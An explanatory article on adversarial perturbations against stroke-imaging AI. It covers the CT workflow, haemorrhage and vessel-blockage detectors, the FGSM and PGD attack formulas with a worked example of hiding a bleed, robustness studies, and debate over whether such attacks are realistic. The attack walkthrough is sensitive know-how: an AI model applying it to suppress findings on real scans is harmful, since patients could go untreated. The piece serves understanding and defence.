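# Adversarial inputs to diagnostic imaging AI and their effect on stroke detection

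## Stroke scans, the software that reads them, and adversarial inputs

An adversarial input to diagnostic imaging software is a medical image that someone has altered to make the software misread it. The alteration is often too slight for a person to see. A radiologist, the doctor who reads medical images, may still easily find a bleed or tumour on the altered scan that the software misses.

Stroke is an unusually demanding use for such software because doctors have minutes to act on a brain scan and the two main kinds of stroke call for opposite treatments. Researchers disagree about how much adversarial inputs matter in practice. Some see them as an urgent security threat, some as a crime that hardly anyone would bother to commit, and others mainly as a way to test models for weaknesses. Few experiments have used stroke scans, so much of the argument relies on results from other kinds of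 medical images.

### From the scanner to treatment

Most strokes are ischaemic, meaning that a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. The Global Burden of Disease Study, as cited in *Sonothrombolysis for Ischemic Stroke*, attributed 62.4% of the world's new strokes in 2019 to blocked arteries, 27.9% to bleeding within the brain and 9.7% to bleeding into the space around it. Intracranial haemorrhage is the wider term for any bleeding inside the skull, including after a head injury.

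Suppose a 68-year-old woman loses her speech and the use of her right arm at nine in the morning and reaches an emergency department at ten. Doctors cannot tell from her symptoms alone whether an artery has blocked or burst, so her first scan is a plain head CT. This is an X-ray scan without injected dye, on which fresh blood looks bright and dead brain tissue looks dark. The *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) recommends a plain CT or an MRI for every such patient before any attempt to restore blood flow. It also recommends that hospitals organise themselves to do the scan as fast as possible, for example within 25 minutes.

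The scan's main purpose at this point is to exclude bleeding. Alteplase and tenecteplase, the standard drugs for ischaemic stroke, dissolve clots, and clotting limits blood loss from a burst vessel. The treatment protocol in *Evaluating the Safety and Efficacy of Intravenous Thrombolysis in Acute Ischemic Stroke* lists haemorrhage on imaging as a contraindication to alteplase. If the woman's scan shows no blood and nothing else rules the drug out, her doctors can give it until half past one, four and a half hours after her symptoms began.

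Doctors do not have to see the blockage before giving the clot-dissolving drug, and on plain CT they often cannot. According to *Current state and advancements of imaging in acute ischemic stroke* (Al-Salahat, Pirahanchi and colleagues, 2025), large areas of dying cortex may stay invisible for up to three hours, and plain CT can miss around 40% of infarcts (areas of dead tissue) even by 24 hours. Unremarkable scans are therefore common in patients who should receive the drug, so if software failed to flag a haemorrhage, the missing flag would not look odd.

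Doctors cannot simply take longer over the scan to be safe, because brain tissue dies while they wait. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Chaudhary, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.9 million neurons die each minute in a typical large-vessel stroke. It also cites drug trials showing that doctors who give alteplase within 90 minutes of onset need to treat about five patients for one additional good outcome, compared with about fifteen between three and four and a half hours. The benefit shrinks over that period, but the relative increase in fatal bleeding from alteplase stays about the same. The tissue at stake is the penumbra, a zone around the dead core that has stopped working but can recover if blood returns. According to *Stimulating the Facial Nerve to Treat Ischemic Stroke*, the penumbra rapidly turns into core.

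The woman's second scan is CT angiography (CTA), for which staff inject a dye that makes the arteries stand out. It can reveal a large vessel occlusion (LVO), which is a blockage of a major brain artery. A specialist can often remove the blockage through a catheter, in a procedure called thrombectomy. Patients may qualify for thrombectomy up to 24 hours after they were last known to be well. Some hospitals give the drug between the two scans so that CTA doesn't delay it. Chaudhary and colleagues describe this arrangement in Helsinki, where a set of such changes cut the median in-hospital delay to 20 minutes.

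Patients who arrive late may need a third scan, CT perfusion, which tracks the dye through the tissue and estimates how much is dead and how much is salvageable (the penumbra). The stroke centre in *Associations between inflammatory-lipid indices and clinical outcomes in ischemic stroke patients* used it for patients more than six hours from onset. The centre considered thrombectomy when the penumbra was at least 15 millilitres and the mismatch ratio, which compares salvageable with dead tissue, was at least 1.8.

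### What the software does

Software now assists at each of these steps. On the plain CT, haemorrhage detectors check for blood, and some also report its location, such as inside the brain tissue or under the membranes that cover it. Research models sometimes combine the tasks. For example, the model in *Brain Stroke Classification Using CT Scans with Transformer-Based Models and Explainable AI* (Qari and Thafar, 2025) sorts CT images into ischaemic stroke, haemorrhagic stroke and no stroke.

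Other programs score early infarction on the same plain CT. They automate ASPECTS, a scale that divides the territory of the middle cerebral artery into ten regions and gives one point for each region that looks normal, so a low score means widespread damage. Human readers often disagree about this score, which is one reason for automating it. The signs of early infarction are faint, and Al-Salahat and colleagues describe a display setting for early stroke in which the range from black to white covers only 8 Hounsfield units (HU), which measure CT brightness on a scale where water is 0.

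LVO detectors analyze the CTA. One commercial product, e-CTA from the British company Brainomix, first removes the skull from the image and aligns the brain to a standard position. It then extracts the blood vessels, uses a neural network to look for a blockage, and compares vessel density between the two halves of the brain. It covers only the internal carotid artery inside the skull and the middle cerebral artery, so it would miss a blockage at the back of the brain even without an attack.

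Other programs outline lesions by marking every pixel that belongs to an infarct or a bleed, or map the core and penumbra on a perfusion scan. They output a volume, which doctors compare with cut-offs like the 15 millilitres above. Al-Salahat and colleagues cite a comparison of stroke centres in which estimates of ischaemia differed significantly, mostly because of the vendors' algorithms rather than how the hospitals acquired the scans.

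The harm from a wrong output depends partly on how the hospital uses the software. Triage software reorders a worklist or sends an alert so that a doctor opens a suspicious scan sooner, but the doctor still reads every scan. If the software misses a bleed, the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue and the patient loses the time an alert would have saved. Diagnostic software produces the finding itself, so its mistake can directly affect the treatment decision. Decision-support software falls between the two because it marks the image, and a doctor then interprets the image with the marks in view.

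That last arrangement can change what doctors conclude. Nagaratnam, Mathieson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, showed 20 CTA cases, half of them with an LVO, to 21 British clinicians, with and without the output of e-CTA. The clinicians recognised 94% of the LVOs with the software and 82% without it. The study was small, and some of its authors work for Brainomix. It also counted requests for a second opinion as wrong answers, and clinicians made these requests more often without the software. The change in accuracy varied between clinicians, from a gain of 44% to a loss of 10%. Still, the software's output affected the readings, so an incorrect output could presumably lead clinicians towards a wrong answer.

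### From pixels to a flag

*Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification* (Burduja, Ionescu and Verga, 2020) describes one such program, a haemorrhage detector for head CT. A head CT is a stack of slices, each a grid of 512 × 512 pixels, and each pixel holds a density in HU. Most monitors can display only 256 shades of grey, so radiologists pick a window of densities to spread across them. The usual brain window is centred on 40 HU and is 80 HU wide. Densities of 0 HU or less appear black, those of 80 HU or more appear white, and each shade of grey covers about a third of a HU. Burduja and colleagues prepared each slice in three different windows, stacked the three images and halved the width and height. The model receives 256 × 256 × 3 numbers per slice, or nearly 200,000.

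Those numbers pass through a convolutional neural network. Its first layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a high value wherever the pixels match its pattern, such as an edge or a bar. Later layers combine these values to detect textures and shapes. For each type of haemorrhage, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the resulting features and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the filters automatically, over hundreds of thousands of labelled slices, until the scores agree with the labels. In this design, a second network then processes the features of all the slices together and can correct an erratic score on a single slice.

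The software flags a scan when its score is above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a scan that scores 0.52 is flagged and one that scores 0.48 is not. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 100 patients, 20 of whom have a haemorrhage.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 18 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
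| No haemorrhage | 4 (false positives) | 76 (true negatives) | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the test flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged, here 76 of 80, or 95%. A false negative is a missed finding, and a false positive is a false alarm. If someone alters one of the 18 correctly flagged scans so that its score drops below the threshold, sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, but accuracy, the share of all 100 answers that are right, falls only from 94% to 93%. Many experiments report only accuracy, but readers need sensitivity to know how many strokes the software would miss.

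### What makes an input adversarial

*Generalizability vs. Robustness* (Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, 2018) gives a formal definition. Let *F* be a trained model and *X* an image to which it gives the correct answer *Y*. An adversarial image is *X* + *r*, where *r*, the adversarial perturbation, is the smallest change to the pixels that makes *F*(*X* + *r*) differ from *Y*. Researchers usually cap the perturbation at a size ε, the most that any pixel may change, as a fraction of the pixel range. On the brain window, which has a range of 80 HU, an ε of 0.01 lets each pixel change by up to 0.8 HU. On the full scale of a CT file, which covers thousands of HU, the same ε would allow changes of tens of HU, so a value of ε means little without the pixel range.

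Every scan also contains noise, the random grain produced by the physics of the scanner. Noise can cause errors too, but a perturbation is computed to push the score in a chosen direction. To compare the two, Paschali and colleagues made noisy copies of their test images that were as similar to the originals as the adversarial copies were, by a standard measure. Inside the network, the noisy copies stayed near the originals, while the adversarial ones moved towards other diagnoses. The researchers acknowledge that such adversarial images may never arise in naturally acquired data. They used them to test how a model behaves at its limits, not to predict real attacks.

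An attacker could instead use an image generator to erase a bleed from the scan or add one. The altered scan shows different anatomy, so even a careful doctor who trusted it would be misled along with the software. An adversarial perturbation leaves the bleed visible, so a doctor who reads the scan independently might still catch it.

Adversarial inputs also differ from corrupted training data. An attacker who corrupts training data tampers with the examples or labels a model learns from, before any hospital uses it. This alters the model's weights and can affect its results even on scans that nobody has touched. An adversarial input changes only the image given to the model.

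An attacker's options depend on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel affects the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and must either send images to the model and study its outputs or build the perturbation on a substitute model. Transfer means that a perturbation built on one model also works against another. Paschali and colleagues used substitute models, testing each network with images they had made using independently trained networks.

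A competent programmer could build a substitute for stroke software without access to any hospital or vendor, because Burduja and colleagues published their code and trained their detector on scans from an open competition with 1,345 participants. A perturbation made on that substitute would not necessarily transfer to a commercial product.

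## How a small change to a scan can hide a finding

An attacker who has a model's weights can find a harmful perturbation with much the same calculation used to train the model. Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong an answer is. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, the usual loss is −ln(*p*), which is about 0.13 when *p* is 0.88 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.10. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss.

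### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very simple attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It changes every pixel once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered image, y the correct label and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient has one number for each pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel would increase the loss and negative if darkening it would. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes in brightness by the same amount, ε, even if that pixel alone has very little effect on the loss.

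Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a general test of robustness. Each step is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

In this formula, xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the size of a step. Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500 on a scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.004 and α = 0.0004. Ten steps upwards take it to 0.504. An eleventh would take it to 0.5044, so the projection puts it back at 0.504. If the gradient for that pixel changes sign between steps, the pixel can reverse direction, which is impossible with FGSM's single step.

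PGD usually starts from a random point within the allowed range. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations but very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

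Both formulas push the model away from the correct label, and any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer. To turn "haemorrhage" into "normal", they compute the loss as if "normal" were the correct label and move the pixels so that this loss falls, which changes the plus sign to a minus:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, "normal"))

Targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent for a detector with only two possible answers. They can differ for a detector that also names the type of bleed, like the one Burduja and colleagues built. An untargeted attack might make that detector mistake a bleed under the brain's membranes for one inside the brain tissue, but the detector would still flag the scan. To hide the bleed, the attacker has to push the score for every type below the threshold. If a single positive slice is enough to flag the scan, the attacker has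 to do this on every slice that shows blood.

### An example with invented numbers

This example, including its arithmetic, is invented, and its haemorrhage detector is much simpler than a real one. The detector multiplies each pixel value in a 512 × 512 slice by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score *s*. It converts the score into a probability of haemorrhage with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each of the 262,144 weights is either +0.004 or −0.004. One slice shows a bleed and scores +2, which gives a probability of 0.88, so the detector flags it.

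The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by ε = 0.004 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes lowers the score by 0.004 × 0.004, or 0.000016. On its own that is negligible, but all 262,144 changes push in the same direction:

0.000016 × 262,144 ≈ 4.19

The score falls from +2 to −2.19 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.10, so the flag disappears. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the score can shift by up to ε·*m*·*n*, where *n* is the number of pixels and *m* is the average weight size.

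Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.004. About half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel out. The net change typically grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. The square root of 262,144 is 512, and 512 × 0.000016 is about 0.008, so the score would still be very close to 2. The computed perturbation moves the score 512 times as far, although it changes no pixel by more than the random one does.

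Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images altered with FGSM at ε = 0.25. That ε is far larger than the one in the invented example because these images have only 784 pixels, so each pixel has to change more. The digits remained legible because the originals are almost pure black and white.

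Real detectors are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same explanation to hold, since engineers choose near-linear components to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation were exactly right, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lie on different pieces, and that the path between them is significantly less linear than a path in a random direction.

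This result refutes the strict version of the linear explanation, but many small changes can still add up if neighbouring pieces slope in roughly the same direction. Mądry and colleagues report that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations. At larger ε, the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide, which is why PGD recomputes it at each step. The invented example therefore explains how tiny changes can have a large effect, but it cannot be used to predict the ε a particular stroke detector would withstand.

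In the linear example, the harmful pattern depends only on the weights, so it would lower the score of every scan. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern like this that causes errors on most images when added to them. In a deep network, the gradient differs between images, so the attacker has to search for a pattern that works on many of them.

The same pattern would also lower the scores of a second linear detector if most of its weights had the same signs as the first detector's, which is a simple case of transfer.

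A patch changes only one small area of the scan, where the attacker can give the pixels any value. In the example, a patch of about 1,050 pixels (roughly 32 × 32) could lower the score by 4.19 if each pixel could change by the full range from black to white. A doctor could probably see such a patch.

### The same change in Hounsfield units

On the brain window, an ε of 0.004 is 0.32 HU, or about one shade of grey. Whether such a small change survives depends on where the attacker makes it. If the CT file stores whole HU, a pixel changed from 35 to 35.32 rounds back to 35. An attacker who can alter the image inside the software, after it has converted the pixels to decimals, avoids this rounding.

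Rounding to whole HU is weak protection, though. The smallest change that can survive it is 1 HU, which is 0.0125 of the window, or about three times the original ε. In the invented example, changing one pixel by that amount shifts the score by 0.00005. The attacker could get the same drop of 4.19 by changing about 84,000 pixels, or 32% of the slice, and changing 40,000 would be enough to bring the score down to the threshold. Most of these pixels would have to be in the brain, because air and bone lie outside the window and stay solid black or white after a change of 1 HU.

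How the software prepares the image also affects the strength of a perturbation. The other two windows that Burduja and colleagues used are 200 and 380 HU wide, so a change of 1 HU is only 0.005 of the first window's range and 0.0026 of the second's. Their program also shrinks each slice, which may blend neighbouring pixels and weaken a perturbation made at full size. An attacker who knows about these steps can include them in the gradient calculation.

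CT scanners produce noise well above the 0.32 HU perturbation. *Influence of Sinogram Affirmed Iterative Reconstruction of CT Data* reports measurements on a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient. With standard image reconstruction, the noise (the standard deviation of the background) was 10.4 HU at the lowest radiation dose and 3.8 HU at the highest. The strongest noise-reducing reconstruction lowered the noise at the highest dose to 1.8 HU, still almost six times the perturbation.

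This noise has little effect on the invented detector because it is random. If the noise in each pixel were independent of the noise in its neighbours, 3.8 HU of it would typically move the score by about 0.1. The perturbation changes each pixel by only a twelfth as much but moves the score about forty times as far.

Early infarcts are also faint. Mair, Alzahrani and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility and diagnostic accuracy of using brain attenuation changes on CT*, compared the density of affected tissue with that of the same place on the other side of the brain in 342 scans from 200 patients. On their fitted curve, the affected tissue had 86% of the normal density after 3 hours, 82% after 4.5 hours and 79% after 6 hours. Normal tissue averaged 30.8 HU, so the differences are roughly 4.3, 5.5 and 6.5 HU. The team sampled the darkest part of each lesion and chose patients whose infarcts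 were obvious on later scans, so a typical early infarct may be even fainter.

In *Assessing Brain Tissue Viability on Nonenhanced Computed Tomography After Ischemic Stroke*, Alzahrani, Zhang and colleagues (2023) separated the dead core from the penumbra in 142 patients scanned a median of 261 minutes after onset. The core was 7.9 HU darker than the opposite side of the brain, but the penumbra was only 2.6 HU darker. A difference of 2.6 HU corresponds to a 1% increase in water content, according to a laboratory gel measurement they cite.

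A difference of 2.6 Hounsfield units (HU) is smaller than the noise in a single pixel on many scans. Doctors and software can detect it only because it covers a large area, so the noise averages out. Software that scores early infarction must therefore respond to average differences of a few HU.

A small change to a scan can erase the finding as well as fool the software. An attacker who brightened the whole penumbra by 1 HU would remove more than a third of its average contrast, and 3 HU would remove all of it. At that point a doctor might miss the area too. A bleed is bright enough on CT to stay visible after changes of this size.

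### Why medical models may be especially sensitive

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, argue that medical models are easier to attack than models for everyday photographs. They trained networks to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. All were versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network originally designed for everyday photographs. The attacks were white-box and untargeted.

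With ε = 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy from 91% to 0% on the retinal images, from 94% to 0% on the X-rays and from 88% to 0.4% on the skin images. FGSM was nearly as effective on the retinal images and X-rays but left 30% accuracy on the skin images. On the X-rays, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.6% even at ε = 0.3/255. That change is less than half a shade of grey, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round it away. The result is evidence of the model's sensitivity, but an attacker who could only replace such files could not use that perturbation.

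For comparison, Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on everyday photographs often needed an ε above 8/255. Those attacks were targeted, meaning they had to produce one particular wrong answer out of many. This is harder than producing any wrong answer, or fooling a model that has only two answers, so some of the eightfold gap may come from the type of attack.

In one of their two explanations for the sensitivity, Ma and colleagues suggest that the complex biological textures in medical images make the model's output depend on large areas that have little to do with the disease. They consider this only a partial answer, since some everyday photographs have complex textures too.

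Ma and colleagues put more weight on the shape of the loss surface. To map it, they moved an image step by step in two adversarial directions, by up to 8/255 in each, and plotted the loss as height. The surface rose steeply around medical images and stayed fairly flat around everyday ones, so a small change to a medical image can produce a large loss. They attribute the steepness to oversized networks, which have far more capacity than they need to learn the simple patterns that distinguish, say, a collapsed lung from a healthy one.

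The attacks also changed the network's internal features, and simple detectors trained on those features separated altered from unaltered images with an AUC above 98% (100% means perfect separation). However, the attackers in this experiment did not try to evade the detectors.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* cites work that gives other reasons for the sensitivity of medical models: highly standardised images, similar backgrounds and a shortage of labelled examples. At least the first two apply to head CT, since every scan shows the same organ on the same density scale.

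Ma and colleagues used the same size of network throughout, so they did not test whether size was the cause. Earlier work by Mądry and colleagues is evidence against that explanation, because they found that larger networks were more robust on handwritten digits and everyday objects. This was true even of networks trained only on unaltered images, although in that case the benefit was against one-step attacks.

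Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared a plain five-layer network with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers. They used chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, skin images, and OCT scans, which use light to show a cross-section of the retina. The OCT task had four possible answers and the others had two. They first trained the networks in the ordinary way, then repeated the comparison for the ResNets with adversarial training, which uses perturbed images with their correct labels.

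The table shows accuracy (%) on unaltered images and then under PGD. The paper gives ε without a unit, but it appears to be in 255ths of the pixel range.

| Training | Images | Five-layer network | ResNet-8 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chest X-ray, ε = 1 | 96.4 → 88.4 | 97.4 → 15.1 | 96.9 → 0.8 |
| Ordinary | OCT, ε = 2 | 96.3 → 78.4 | 95.5 → 55.9 | 95.2 → 36.1 |
| Adversarial | Chest X-ray, ε = 10 | not tested | 94.0 → 82.1 | 89.9 → 61.1 |
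| Adversarial | OCT, ε = 4 | not tested | 78.1 → 47.3 | 88.7 → 68.0 |

The results with ordinary training largely support Ma and colleagues. The five-layer network was the most robust on all three kinds of image, and ResNet-8 withstood PGD better than the deeper ResNets. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that medical users without the means to defend a model choose the smallest one that performs well enough.

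That advice warrants caution because, for ordinary training, the researchers chose to tabulate results at the ε where the gap between the most and least robust networks was widest. The ResNets' accuracies on unaltered skin and OCT images are also identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows.

It is also unclear whether the five-layer network is the smallest. It has the fewest layers, but it uses large filters and doubles their number at each layer. Calculated from the paper's description, the filters alone contain about 8.5 million weights. The network's robustness might come from its design rather than its size, and the comparison cannot separate these two effects.

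After adversarial training, ResNet-8 was 21 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 under attack on the chest X-rays, but 21 points less accurate on the OCT scans. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network with the best accuracy on unaltered images will usually be the most robust, and that size matters only when accuracies are similar, but their own OCT results do not fit this well. ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 were less accurate than ResNet-8 on unaltered scans, at 71.0% and 62.8%, but more accurate under attack, at 62.6% and 57.1%.

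A more plausible explanation is that the right network size depends on the task's difficulty and the training method. A network has to learn a more complicated boundary between diagnoses if it must also answer correctly for every slightly altered version of each image. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks sometimes failed to learn anything useful when trained this way. ResNet-8 may have had enough capacity for the two-way X-ray task but too little for the four-way OCT task.

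Neither Ma and colleagues nor Rodriguez and colleagues tested brain scans, so their results don't show how large a stroke model should be. The right size may also differ between stroke tasks. Finding a large bleed is probably closer to the X-ray task, while scoring early infarction requires checking ten regions for differences of a few HU and may need a larger network.

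## Three views of the danger

Researchers broadly agree that someone who has a diagnostic model's weights can make it fail. They disagree about whether anyone would bother to attack one, and about why hospitals should care about the weakness if nobody does. Their positions overlap. Samuel Finlayson, for example, is lead author of the best-known case for treating such attacks as a threat to medicine, but he also thinks other problems with medical AI matter far more.

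### Fraud as the motive

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that medicine may be uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks. They had fooled three diagnostic models of their own, but their argument rests largely on financial incentives. American doctors and hospitals earn more when insurers approve more procedures, while insurers save money by refusing them. If a model decides which claims to approve, the people who supply its inputs have a financial interest in its decision.

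A year later, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) took the argument to policymakers in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*. They pointed out that doctors already shape their data to get claims approved. Some commit fraud by billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Others bill truthfully but choose which diagnoses to list. For example, because insurers tend to reject claims for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors to bill for the syndrome's component diseases instead. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, but they argued that the incentives for one may already exist.

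One of the 2018 scenarios starts from the real case of a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. In the scenario, an insurer responds by paying for mole removal only if a melanoma classifier confirms that surgery is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist whose patient has a harmless mole could send in a photograph of someone else's melanoma. Skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer can counter this with software that compares each new image with the patient's earlier ones and with all previous submissions.

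The dermatologist now needs a photograph of this patient's skin that the classifier calls malignant. Perturbing a photograph of the patient produces one, since the perturbation leaves the identifying features intact. If the dermatologist perturbs only photographs of borderline moles, a human auditor can't say from the photograph that the classifier was wrong.

In this scenario, a perturbation becomes worthwhile only after the insurer has blocked easier frauds. The scenario also leaves out that laboratories normally examine removed moles under a microscope. An insurer that collected the results could notice that one dermatologist's "malignant" moles are nearly always harmless.

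Unlike the dermatologist, who wants false alarms, other attackers might want a model to miss findings. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that has to cover eye surgery for every patient a model diagnoses with diabetic eye disease. The insurer could reduce the number of operations by perturbing mildly positive images. A drug company could perturb the CT scans in a cancer trial so that software measures the tumours as smaller than they are. The *Science* article also describes a well-meaning attacker, a doctor who is certain that her patient needs an opioid and types phrases into the record that will make a risk model approve the prescription.

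In the 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues also argue that medical technology makes attacks easier. Most successful medical imaging models began as one of a few networks trained on everyday photographs, so an attacker can guess the design and build a similar substitute. Radiographers take scans in standard positions, so, unlike a sticker on a road sign, a perturbation doesn't have to survive changes of angle and lighting.

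Hospitals are also slow to change their software. In 2013, most still recorded diagnoses with a coding system published in 1978, although its replacement had existed since 1990. By one estimate, the switch cost large centres up to $20 million each. A vulnerable diagnostic model could similarly stay in use for years after researchers found a fix.

In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues warned that keeping vulnerable models out of hospitals until someone fixes them "might do more harm than good", because the models could help millions of people and adequate resilience was not imminent. They preferred smaller steps, such as storing a hash of each image when it is captured. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Co-author Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor, wanted to "release and iterate as we learn", according to Harvard's Berkman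 Klein Center (2019).

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected to both parts of this plan. He argued that postponing the problem hides the future cost of governing the software, which makes automated diagnosis look cheaper than it is. He also argued that hashes would block doctors who adjust an input because the model is wrong about their patient. If nobody knows the true diagnosis, this workaround looks the same as an attack. This objection is serious for billing records but matters less for stroke scans, because a doctor who disagrees with the software can usually overrule it without altering any pixels.

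Recent papers describe the security threat more directly. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), Dietrich, Gong and Patlas list patient harm, disrupted operations and loss of trust as possible consequences. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls radiology a prime target for cyberattacks. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes the scenario most relevant to stroke detection, in which an attacker could "theoretically" suppress an automated detection. The paper suggests that the threat may grow as hospitals connect AI to triage systems and to PACS, which stores and distributes their images.

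### Easier ways to do harm

Bram van Ginneken, a professor of medical image analysis at Radboud University, told Communications of the ACM that he would worry only if someone tampered with images inside the scanner, which he thought unlikely. He said that after the scan, images go to a hospital database with their integrity secured, for instance by hashes.

That argument works best against an outsider who breaks in and alters stored scans, and less well against the dishonest dermatologist, who takes the photograph and could tamper with it before it is hashed. The hashes would be valid, for example, in the case Finlayson and colleagues describe, where an eye doctor sticks a small patterned patch on the camera lens so that the software reads every image as diseased.

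Matthew Lungren, then associate director of Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, doubted that fraud would motivate such attacks. "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly," he said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). Finlayson said in the same article that there are far more effective ways to kill someone.

Finlayson (2019) answered "Nowhere close!" when asked, in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care. The problems he thought of first included models being used on unfamiliar patient populations, learning irrelevant cues or discriminating. He compared attacks on diagnostic software to pacemaker hacks, which had been possible for over a decade but which few people had felt motivated to carry out. He also thought attacks on imaging systems were not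 very realistic at the time, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading models for approvals.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a similar point about security research in general in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. If attackers can reach their goal more easily without making the model err, a study of perturbations may miss the real risk. They also questioned why a change has to be invisible. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crudely crop the picture to evade a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind.

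The same reasoning applies to stroke, because an intruder who can alter scans in a hospital's archive could also delete them, lock them or swap two patients' images. A perturbation is useful mainly to someone who wants the software to miss a bleed without anyone noticing the tampering, but a doctor who opens the scan can still see the bleed.

Fabricated anatomy would deceive the doctor too. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* presents an explicitly hypothetical scenario in which an intruder puts 47 synthetic images into a hospital's archive. A radiologist sees a convincing lung nodule in one of them, and the patient undergoes a needless biopsy. The intruder needs no knowledge of any diagnostic model.

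An attacker who uses gradients does need that knowledge, or a good substitute model. *CoRPA* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, considers it very unlikely that an attacker would have inside information about a diagnostic model. Experience in network security supports the sceptics. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the security researcher Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues in industry and academia could not identify any real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites a lack of concrete evidence of such attacks on intrusion detectors.

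Hospitals differ from computer networks in ways that weaken the comparison. Network traffic must follow strict rules, which limits what an attacker can change, whereas an attacker can slightly change almost any pixel in a scan. A lack of known cases is also weaker evidence of absence for perturbations than for ransomware, because ransomware victims find out when their systems stop working, while a hospital might mistake a successful perturbation for an ordinary software error.

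*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines attacks that other sources present as real-world cases. It lists several reasons why these cases may pose little risk. In some, the attack would not give a realistic attacker what they wanted. In others, academics carried out the attack without malice, and it is unclear who else would.

Radiologists' recent warnings have focused on other risks. At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, Brendan Kelly of Great Ormond Street Hospital spoke about the ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, which began when someone clicked on an email in March 2021. The attack hit all 54 acute hospitals, and staff had to write reports by hand. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, Kelly says this kind of human error is still the most common way for attackers to get in.

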